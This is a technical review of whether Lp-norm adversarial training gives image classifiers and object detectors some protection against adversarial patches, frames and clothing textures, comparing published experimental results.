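# Whether Lp-norm adversarial training protects image models against adversarial patches

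## Norm-bounded attacks, patches and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. Attackers can change nearly every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, or they can cover a small part of the picture with a conspicuous pattern called an adversarial patch, which in the physical world may be a printed sticker. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, call the faint changes "fully-affecting" and the local, visible ones "partially-affecting".

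The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. Most of this work has used faint changes to the whole image. Researchers disagree about how much training on such changes protects models against patches, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions of the attacks and the training.

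### Threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For image models, the capabilities are usually given as a set of allowed changes, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes as S. An attack on an image x with correct label y succeeds if the attacker finds a change δ in S such that the model gives x + δ a label other than y.

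The set of allowed perturbations, S, must be limited for the problem to be meaningful. An unlimited attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat gray, so no classifier could tell them apart.

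Each defense therefore has its own S, and Carlini and colleagues expect critics to respect it. A successful attack that uses changes outside S is still informative, because it may show that the system is of limited use in practice, but it does not refute the defense, whose designers never claimed to stop those changes. This seems a fair rule for scientific argument, but it is less reassuring to someone operating a camera, because an attacker who can print a patch has no reason to stay within S.

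### Lp norms and the usual budgets

Most defenses define S by the size of δ, and size needs a measure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three in wide use, L0, L2 and L∞; *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) also includes L1. For a change δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the Lp norm is

(|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the norm depends more on the largest absolute change, and L∞ equals that change. L0 is the number of entries that changed, though it is not strictly a norm.

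Suppose a gray image has four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 and gets (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7). Another changes only the first pixel, from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Norm | What it measures | All four pixels moved by 0.1 | One pixel moved by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed pixels | 4 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
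| L2 | Square root of the summed squares | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The nudge and the single bright pixel are equally large changes under L1. The bright pixel is the smaller change under L0 and the larger one under L2 and L∞. The choice of norm therefore determines which attacks count as small. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows the nudge but not the bright pixel, while an L0 limit of one pixel does the reverse.

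An Lp attack is any change whose Lp norm stays within a budget ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The L∞ budgets are fractions of 255 because computers store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. That is about 3% of the full range in either direction, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (three per pixel), and the attacker may change all of them at once. Under the L2 budget, an attacker can change every value by roughly 2.3/255 or change a single value by half its range.

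These budgets are still in use. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper on cleaning attacked images before classification, evaluates at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and at 0.5 under L2 on both.

Croce and colleagues take the budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that no allowed change should alter the true label. Nobody seems to think the norms describe human vision well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the norm ball (all images within ε of the original) as one threat model and not a full theory of perceptual similarity. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to Lp attacks does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but that a model which fails against Lp attacks will almost certainly fail under the realistic ones too. The second claim may not hold for patches, because the definitions allow a model to resist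 every small patch and still fail under a faint change to all pixels.

### Patches and frames

A patch replaces part of the image. The formula, in the form that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, optimize, is

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

Here m is a mask, an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the image, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The patch replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. For the four-pixel image above, the mask (0, 0, 1, 1) and a patch of one white pixel followed by one black pixel give (0.2, 0.4, 1, 0).

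In an Lp attack, δ is the amount the attacker adds to a pixel, but in a patch attack it is the pixel's new value. A patch attack has no ε, so a pixel can take any valid value and may change from black to white, far more than 8/255. The area and shape of the mask limit the attacker instead. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, point out that this resembles an L0 attack in which the changed pixels must form a single block.

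Like ε, the area of a patch has to stay small so that the attack doesn't change the right answer, as it would if the patch hid the object. Karmon and colleagues used 42×42-pixel squares on 299×299-pixel images, about 2% of the area, and put the image-specific ones near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) keep their patches out of the central 10×10 pixels of CIFAR-10 images.

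An adversarial frame is a thin border whose pixels the attacker may set freely. In the main version by Żołna and colleagues, the border goes around the outside of the picture, so the picture grows slightly and none of it is covered. They also tried painting over the outermost pixels, which fits the mask formula directly, with m equal to 1 along the edges. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses frames of this second kind, covering 3% to 5% of the pixels. The attacker can often choose where to place a patch, but a frame's position is fixed and leaves the middle of the picture uncovered.

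Patch attacks predate the term "adversarial patch". In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed eyeglass frames with colors optimized to make face recognition systems misidentify the wearer. Although they are called frames, these are closer to an oddly shaped patch than to an adversarial frame. The glasses were designed for one particular face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made no attempt to disguise the attack and designed a sticker for use in any scene. *LaVAN*, which followed a month later, used smaller patches and focused more on the networks' blind spots than on physical attacks.

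### Varieties of attack

Brown's sticker is a universal patch, optimized to raise the average log-probability of a chosen label over random images, positions and transformations such as rotation and scaling. An image-specific patch has to work on only one picture. With the same area, placement options and access to the model, the image-specific attacker is in principle at least as strong, since they could always use the universal patch. However, they must know the picture beforehand, which somebody who puts a sticker on a table does not. Rao and colleagues train and test on image-specific patches because they want the stronger attack.

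Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and is therefore easier. In face recognition, Sharif and colleagues call these impersonation, where the wearer wants the system to report a specific other person, and dodging, where the wearer wants it to report anyone else.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full internals and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes on other models and tries the result on the target, as Brown and colleagues did when they fitted a patch to four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests for judging a defense. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands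 one with less, but the reverse does not follow, since a transfer attack may fail because the other models were poor substitutes for the target.

These distinctions apply to Lp attacks as well as to patches. They mean that comparisons between experiments can easily mislead, because a universal patch transferred from another network and a white-box patch optimized for a single image are very different tests, even when both cover 2% of the image.

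The usual score is robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues strictly define as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change; robust error is the remainder. Nobody can check every change on a large network, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. For example, if a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. A better attack might make it misclassify 500, which would lower the figure to 40% even though the model is the same. To reduce this problem for Lp attacks, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, each run only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

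### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights to minimize this worst-case loss. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no change in S can flip its predicted label. Computing the maximum exactly would therefore give a guarantee for changes in S, but not for changes outside it.

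Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the attacker searches. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step search. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by the whole budget in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and corrects itself along the way. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) Under an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

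1. Start at a random point within the budget, with each pixel value shifted by some amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the weights still.
3. Move each value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range to the edge of that range.
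5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. A value that was 100 in the original image might start at 105 and move to 107 and then 109, which the projection would reduce to 108.

The trainer then updates the weights to lower the loss on these attacked images and computes new attacks for the next batch. New attacks are needed because the worst change for the old weights may not be the worst for the updated ones. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, supports this procedure: under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere, which violates these conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on experiments to address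 them.

Patch training needs very little new machinery. Rao and colleagues write the inner problem as

max over m and δ of L(θ, (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, y),

and leave the outer minimum over the weights where it was. The search starts from random patch values between 0 and 1. The gradient step applies only inside the mask, and the projection clips values to the valid range without any ε. Some versions also let the attack shift the patch around the image. Rao and colleagues make half of each batch clean images, which adds an ordinary loss term to the objective, but that is a choice about accuracy on clean images and is just as available to someone training on Lp attacks. The real difference lies in the set that the inner search explores.

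A model's results on the common benchmarks are little help in predicting whether training against norm-bounded attacks protects it from patches. The *RobustBench* leaderboards cover L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions, such as naturally occurring image damage. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which aims to test models on kinds of change they did not meet in training, adds L1 attacks but not patches. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defenses against small changes might not hold against large local ones, but they fitted their patches to standard ImageNet networks, so the warning was a conjecture for adversarially trained models. Wu and colleagues later tested it as an open question for computer vision. One can also ask the reverse question, whether a model trained against patches resists norm-bounded attacks.

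## The case that Lp training does not protect against patches

The view that Lp training leaves a model vulnerable to patches rests largely on the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The theoretical argument is that adversarial training prepares a model only for changes in the allowed set S, and a patch usually falls outside the common Lp budgets, so the training objective gives no reason to expect protection. Only experiments can show whether some protection still appears as a side effect.

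### Where the question came from

A version of this problem arose in computer security before it arose in computer vision. Programs that detect malware in PDF files represent each file as a list of features, and developers often train them against simulated attacks that make small changes directly to those features. A real attacker has to produce a working file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the simplified training protects against attacks that produce working files. It had limited effect for detectors that examine a file's structure, but it worked for detectors that examine its content. Tong and Vorobeychik then studied the same question for images with Wu, where the Lp attack is the simplification and a sticker is an attack someone could physically make.

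Wu and colleagues call their tests the first investigation of this question for deep vision models, which seems right, although others had already trained models on patches. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers against universal patches and called the result the first defense against them. For patches, they compared their method only with ordinary training, so their results don't show whether Lp training would have helped. They did report a related surprise on CIFAR-10, which shows that the protection can fail even within the same norm. Standard adversarial training gave no robustness to a single faint pattern added to every image, apparently because the pattern, at 16/255, was larger than the changes used in training.

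### The attacks and the standard defenses

Wu and colleagues used two small recognition tasks, one with the faces of ten people and the other with 16 kinds of traffic sign. They chose three well-known physical attacks and simulated them on digital images:

- eyeglass frames in the style of Sharif and colleagues, covering 6.5% of a face image;
- stickers on 40 stop signs, in the form of small rectangles at fixed places;
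- universal patches like that of Brown and colleagues, covering between 5% and 25% of the image.

They tested two defenses against these attacks, both then the leading general-purpose methods. One was L∞ training with PGD, in its plain form and in a version that increases ε during training. The other was randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label.

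Smoothing comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee is about an Lp norm. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the winning label, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Take σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and suppose 99% of the copies agree. Then R is about 0.58. A 7×7 patch on a color image controls 147 values, and moving each of them by half its range makes a change with an L2 norm of about 6.1, more than ten times the guaranteed radius. Smoothing may still help against such a patch in practice, but its theorem is silent about it. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) later redesigned the method so that the guarantee covers patches.

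### Training on occlusions instead

Wu and colleagues also built a defense of their own. It keeps the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues and replaces only the inner attack. Their rectangular occlusion attack has two stages:

1. Slide a plain gray rectangle of fixed size across the image, a few pixels at a time, and record the model's loss at each position.
2. Leave the rectangle where the loss was highest, and run PGD on the pixels inside it, which may take any valid value.

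Searching for a position takes the most computation. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) reran the method with its original settings. They moved 70×70 rectangles five pixels at a time across 224×224 faces, and 7×7 rectangles two pixels at a time across 32×32 signs. That makes 961 positions for every face and 169 for every sign, and each position needs a pass through the network. A variant that needs less computation calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and tries the gray rectangle only in the regions where the gradient is largest.

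Occlusion training uses a gray rectangle to choose the patch's position before generating its pattern. Li and Ji object that the best place for a gray rectangle may not be the best place for the finished patch. They trained a second network to produce the pattern and position together. Classifiers trained against that network kept 94.9% accuracy under the eyeglass attack, compared with 85.9% for the best occlusion-trained model. The gray search is evidently a compromise, but it was good enough for the comparison Wu and colleagues wanted to make.

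The rectangles used in training don't look much like two of the three test attacks. Eyeglass frames are thin and curved, and the stop-sign stickers are several separate blocks. If an occlusion-trained model resists these two attacks, it must have learned something about strong local changes in general, beyond how to ignore one rectangle.

### What the tests found

After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network classified 25% of the stop signs correctly, compared with 42.5% for the L∞-trained network, 62.5% for smoothing and 90.5% for the occlusion-trained network. There were 40 signs, so the L∞-trained network classified seven more correctly than the undefended one. The 90.5% does not correspond to a whole number of signs and is presumably an average over several runs. The 95% confidence interval for 17 correct signs out of 40 is roughly 29% to 58%. The gap between L∞ training and no defense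 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between L∞ training and occlusion training is far too large for that.

The defenses rank similarly against the eyeglass attack. In Li and Ji's rerun, after 300 attack steps, accuracy was 0% for the undefended face network, 36.6% for the L∞-trained one, and 81.9% and 85.9% for the two versions of occlusion training. Their L∞-trained sign network also scored 42.5% against the stickers, exactly as in the original. The rerun is reassuring about the method but is only weakly independent evidence, because Li and Ji copied the tasks, the selection of signs and most of the settings.

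Universal patches produce a less tidy picture. The table shows the accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured at three points.

| Task and patch size | Undefended | L∞-trained | Occlusion-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 5% of the image | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| Faces, 20% of the image | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| Traffic signs, 5% of the image | 75.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

Their abstract describes L∞ training and smoothing as having "very limited effectiveness", which fits the face results better than the traffic sign results. On faces, L∞ training lowered accuracy by 32 points when the patch was small. It helped when the patch was large, although the model still misclassified three in four faces. On traffic signs, it helped at every patch size. At 5%, it removed nearly half of the undefended network's errors and came within four points of occlusion training, so someone who saw only that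 result would probably conclude that L∞ training works.

It isn't clear why the face model got worse. L∞ training often reduces accuracy on clean images, but that would explain very little of the drop, since Li and Ji's L∞-trained face network still recognized 97.3% of clean faces, compared with 98.9% for the undefended one.

Wu and colleagues trained several versions of each kind of defense and put the best in their summary comparison. This should help L∞ training as much as its rivals, which makes a poor result more convincing. For faces, however, their detailed results include settings that beat the ones chosen as best, so the summary does not show every method at its strongest. The general ranking probably still holds, but a precise figure such as 48.3% is less reliable.

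### Failed training or the wrong threat model

Wu and colleagues attribute the models' poor scores against patches to a mismatch between the threat model used in training and that of the patch attacks, rather than to a failure of the L∞ training. When they attacked the same models with the kind of L∞ changes used in training, the models resisted them.

The control is weaker than this conclusion needs. At a budget of 16/255, the models trained for that budget kept 36% accuracy on faces and 54% on signs. An undefended face network has no accuracy left at that budget, so the training helped considerably. But 36% is still low for a model tested on its own threat model, and it is lower than the 48.3% in the table for a 5% patch. The two figures may come from models with different training settings. Even so, they don't show a model that resists the attacks it was trained on but fails against patches.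 Some of the weakness against patches could come from training that did not fully work even against Lp attacks.

Li and Ji's results make a better control, although they were not designed as one. Their L∞-trained face network kept 96.1% accuracy under an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, but 32.8% under the rectangular occlusion attack, which covered 10% of the pixels, and 30.5% under Li and Ji's own patch attack. The occlusion-trained network kept 88.1% and 86.9% under the same two patch attacks. If those numbers are sound, the L∞ training succeeded and the model still failed on about two in three patched images, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

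There is some reason to doubt the 95.8% that Li and Ji report for their L∞-trained face network at a budget of 16/255. Wu and colleagues found 36% for a model trained at the same budget on the same kind of task. Better training might account for part of the gap, and the attack for the rest. Li and Ji's tests at a range of budgets used PGD with a step size of 20, and if that is on the same scale as ε, a single step is larger than the whole budget. Such an attack would move pixel values from one edge of the allowed range to the other and couldn't make fine adjustments. It broke the undefended network completely, but a robust network may need a more careful search. The true figure is probably between 36% and 96%, and the mismatch explanation is stronger the closer the figure is to 96%.

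With the same networks and data, replacing the L∞ attack in training with an occlusion attack raised accuracy on faces with a 5% patch from 48.3% to 98.7%. The networks could therefore learn to resist patches from that data, but L∞ training did not give them the right kind of examples. Conversely, occlusion-trained models do badly under L∞ attacks in Wu and colleagues' tests.

The L∞-trained sign network did better than the undefended one at every patch size, so L∞ training gave it some protection against patches. The mismatch between the threat model used in training and patch attacks seems to explain why that protection falls short, but not why the training helps at all.

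### How hard the attacks pushed

The most serious limit of the patch experiments is that the patches were universal. Rao and colleagues make this criticism, and their results on CIFAR-10 show how much it can matter. Their best patch-trained model had an error rate of 9.1% against universal patches aimed at one target label, but 45.1% when the attacker could optimize the patch's content and position for each image.

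L∞ training may have appeared to harm face recognition mainly because the universal patches used in the test were weak. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the undefended network still recognized 80.7% of faces carrying a 5% patch. Li and Ji's image-specific patches of the same area fooled an undefended face network 88.4% of the time. With 10% of the pixels, they fooled it 99.5% of the time, while the L∞-trained network kept 30.5% accuracy, so L∞ training helped against the stronger attack. It still left most faces unprotected against both kinds of patch.

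Weak attacks can also make patch training look more effective than it is. Rao and colleagues trained a model on randomly placed patches, and its error rate was 18.1% after a 100-step attack and 57.2% after a 1,000-step attack. The attack's starting point also matters. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) tested an earlier defense that trains a model against one constantly updated pattern. The model kept 41% accuracy when the attack started from random noise, but only 9% when it started from a piece of a real photograph. These results concern other models, and the stop-sign test did run for 1,000 steps. Still, figures such as 98.7% for occlusion-trained face models are best read as upper bounds, and the gap between occlusion training and L∞ training may be smaller than it looks.

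The use of simulated attacks is less of a problem. A printed sticker has to work despite changes in lighting, angle and ink, while a digital patch reaches the model exactly as designed. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *FACESEC* that accuracy under the simulated attack is a lower bound on accuracy under the physical one. All the models in the comparison would probably be somewhat more robust in front of a camera than these results suggest.

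### Larger tests

*FACESEC* also addresses the small scale of the original face task. Tong and colleagues, again including Vorobeychik, applied occlusion training to five face recognition networks, using 100 identities. It still worked against eyeglasses and stickers on the type of network used in the original study, with accuracy above 70%. But a new attack, a face mask printed with a coarse grid of colors, succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five occlusion-trained networks. On the fifth, FaceNet, occlusion training cut the mask attack's success rate from 100% to 24% but did much less against eyeglasses and stickers.

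This undermines the claim in Wu and colleagues' abstract to have found an effective generic defense, since a differently shaped occlusion defeated it on most networks. But it fits the broader idea that a model resists little beyond what it was trained on, which here applies to their own defense. It also means that a result on one face network does not reliably predict the result on another, so the L∞ results on faces should be treated with caution too.

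Developers of later defenses have often trained on patches directly. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), which deals with systems that judge distance from a single camera, limits how many pixels its training attacks can change, but not by how much, on the grounds that a physical attack needs strong changes to keep working as the lighting, distance and viewing angle vary. *IPG* (2025) generates patches for the adversarial training of object detectors and then attacks the trained detector with patches it has not seen. Patch training also seems to do less harm to accuracy on clean images than L∞ training, which usually lowers it. In Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the error rate on clean images was 9.7% with ordinary training and 8.8% with their strongest patch training.

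The claim that L∞ training barely helps has less support on larger image collections. Li and Ji ran an image patch attack on ImageNet classifiers, with patches covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy under attack was 0.7% for the undefended network, 37.8% for the L∞-trained one, and 51.1% and 53.7% for the occlusion-trained ones. All the defended networks had about 62% accuracy on clean images, so the patch lowered accuracy by about 25 points for the L∞-trained network and by 8 to 11 points for the occlusion-trained ones. With patches covering 5% of the picture, the L∞-trained network classified only 12.0% of images correctly, while the occlusion-trained ones still classified about half correctly. The attack may not have been at full strength. With 1% patches, it left the undefended network with 41.4% accuracy, but elsewhere in the paper an attack of the same name and size fooled such a network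 89% of the time. Still, Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, also found a benefit under a stronger white-box attack. Their L∞-trained ImageNet models kept between 14.5% and 21.4% accuracy, compared with at most 4.1% for ordinary models.

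## The case that Lp training protects in part

The case for partial protection is that a network given L∞ training, which uses only faint changes to the whole image, usually resists patches better than an ordinary network does, even though its training included no patches. If that is right, the two kinds of attack must have something in common. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that L∞ training makes a model safe from patches, which hardly anyone would make.

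### White-box patches on ImageNet

The clearest evidence comes from Croce and Hein, who compared ordinary and L∞-trained versions of three networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a conventional convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into 16×16-pixel squares and relates them to one another. XCiT-S combines the two approaches. The L∞ training budget was 4/255. The adversarial patches also measured 16×16 pixels, on 224×224 images, so each covered about 0.5% of the picture.

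Croce and Hein's attack was a far harder test than the universal patches of Wu and colleagues. For each image, they tried 365 patch positions, of which 196 matched the transformer's grid of squares and 169 lay across the corners where four squares meet. They optimized a patch at every position for 20 gradient steps, kept the fifth of the positions with the highest loss, and ran another 480 steps at each of those. The attack had full access to the model and took about 42,000 steps per image, and one successful patch was enough to count the model as having failed on that image.

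L∞ training nevertheless raised accuracy under patch attack from 1.2% to 14.5% for ResNet-50, from 0.0% to 21.4% for DeiT-S, and from 4.1% to 18.7% for XCiT-S. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of two or three points, so chance can't explain gains of 13 to 21 points. Under L∞ attacks at the training budget, the three L∞-trained networks scored between 35.6% and 41.7%. Their accuracy against patches was therefore between two fifths and three fifths of their accuracy against the attack they were trained to resist.

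Some of the measured gain could be false. Adversarial training sometimes makes a network's gradients less informative, so an attack that follows gradients fails even though a successful change exists. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports this problem for attacks that change a few scattered pixels. On four L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 9% to 10% under its best gradient attack, but only 5% to 7% under a combination of attacks that included random search, which needs no gradients. The paper attributes the problem mainly to the search for which pixels to change. Croce and Hein avoid most of that search by trying positions one after another, so their figures are probably less affected. They tried only 365 of the nearly 44,000 positions where a 16×16 square fits, and a finer search would presumably find some more failures, though it would have to find a great many to remove the whole gain.

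### Which networks keep more

If patch resistance were simply a by-product of L∞ robustness, the network that resists L∞ attacks best should also resist patches best. Croce and Hein tested four more L∞-trained networks, including ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. They also attacked all seven with an adversarial frame two pixels wide. The table shows the accuracy of the L∞-trained versions.

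| L∞-trained network | No attack | L∞ attack | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9% | 44.0% | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2% | 38.2% | 16.4% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2% | 36.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9% | 36.7% | 16.3% | 24.3% |
| DeiT-S | 66.4% | 35.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

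The two rankings agree only in part. ConvNeXt-T comes first against both L∞ attacks and patches, but DeiT-S, the weakest of the seven under L∞ attacks, practically ties with it on patches. Without DeiT-S, the two rankings would be nearly the same. With only seven networks, this one exception makes it unclear whether there is a general relationship. Someone who picks a network by its L∞ score could therefore miss one that resists patches about as well.

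The results against frames fit the pattern even less. ConvNeXt-T is the worst of the seven models against frames, and DeiT-S is the best. The two versions of ResNet-50 both have 36.7% accuracy under L∞ attacks but differ by almost five points against frames, so details of the training recipe seem to matter as well as network design.

A two-pixel frame contains 1,776 pixels, about seven times as many as the patch, yet six of the seven networks did better against the frame than against the patch, presumably because the attacker can't move the frame over the object. However, Croce and Hein did not attack any ordinary networks with frames, so their results show how much accuracy an L∞-trained network has left under a frame attack, but not how much of it the training added.

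### Detecting people

There is also some unexpected evidence for this view from object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as name them. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to defend detectors against attacks that could be carried out physically. They used L∞ training as a baseline but expected little from it, because nobody can make a faint change to every pixel of a real scene.

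Li and colleagues ran their main tests on person detection with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. One attack was a printed-style patch designed to hide a person from the detector. The other two were adversarial clothing textures, which cover most of what the person wears. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the cloth, and AdvCaT looks like ordinary camouflage. The researchers ran the attacks digitally and optimized each one against the defended detector with full knowledge of the defense.

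They compared two L∞-trained detectors with ten defenses designed for patches. Most of the ten don't change how the detector is trained. Jedi and SAC, for example, look for the patch in the image and mask or suppress it, and FNC dampens unusually strong signals inside the network. The scores below are AP50, a form of average precision that counts a detector's box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Average precision reflects both how many of the detector's boxes are correct and how many of the people in the images it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

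| Detector | Printed-style patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| With SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| With FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| L∞-trained (MTD) | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| L∞-trained (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

L∞ training added 17 to 19 points against the patch. Against the textures, the undefended detector found almost nobody, while AdvOD, the better of the two L∞-trained detectors, scored 30.5 and 39.6. On photographs without an attack, AdvOD scored 95.9, only slightly below the undefended detector's 96.2. On the computer-generated scenes that Li and colleagues used for the clothing tests, AdvOD scored higher than the undefended detector even without an attack, at 92.5 against 86.4.

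Li and colleagues conclude that L∞ training "outperformed all non-AT defense methods", where AT stands for adversarial training. Their results support this only for the textures, and only for AdvOD. On the patch, Jedi and SAC both score higher than either L∞-trained detector. SAC leads AdvOD by a single point, which may not be meaningful, but Jedi leads by more than eight. Li and colleagues name SAC as the best patch defense on this attack, overlooking Jedi's higher score. Jedi's lead may be partly due to a weaker attack, because they ran Jedi through separate Matlab code, and an attacker can't easily send gradients through such code.

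Against the textures, none of the ten patch defenses scores above 6.0, and AdvOD beats them all by a wide margin. This is probably because a defense that searches for a small suspicious region cannot find one when the pattern covers a whole outfit, and masking the outfit would hide most of the person. L∞ training makes no assumption about where the attack is. MTD has the same advantage but scores only 1.4 against AdvTexture, lower than six of the ten patch defenses.

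The difference between MTD and AdvOD may come from the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts visual features. AdvOD starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, while Li and colleagues reproduced MTD without such a backbone. If so, much of the protection against AdvTexture comes from robust features learned on a large and varied collection of photographs, and L∞ training of the detector alone adds little. The two detectors are much closer against AdvCaT and the printed-style patch, so the backbone can't be the only source of protection.

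The benefit extends to objects other than people. Li and colleagues also put a small patch on every object in pictures from MS-COCO, which has 80 kinds of object. The patches covered 1% to 5% of each object's box, and the attack ran for 200 steps. Under this attack, AP50 was 18.4 for the undefended detector and 30.7 for AdvOD. But with another detector design, FCOS, the L∞-trained version did worse than the undefended one against the printed-style patch. Composite training, which Li and colleagues propose in place of L∞ training, did better than AdvOD against all three attacks in the table.

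### Newer models and other norms

Most of this evidence concerns L∞ training of classifiers and detectors. White-box patch tests seem to be scarce for L2-trained classifiers and for the robust vision-language encoders that developers now build into chatbots that accept images. Work on these encoders usually keeps to L∞ attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) connects language models to image encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data and reports large gains in captioning and question answering under attack, but it uses L∞ limits for both training and attacks. The large-scale backbone appears to have helped AdvOD a lot, so these encoders might also resist patches fairly well, but that is a guess.

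The little evidence on patches points the other way. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that universal patches made from other models removed about 96% of the accuracy of two L∞-trained versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Ordinary encoders lost as much. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a ready-made set of patches for testing classifiers, describes transfer tests of this kind as approximate, but the usual worry is that transferred patches are too weak, and these were strong enough. A better reason for caution is that the attack penalized large patches without fixing their size, so they may have covered much more of the picture than the 0.5% in the ImageNet tests.

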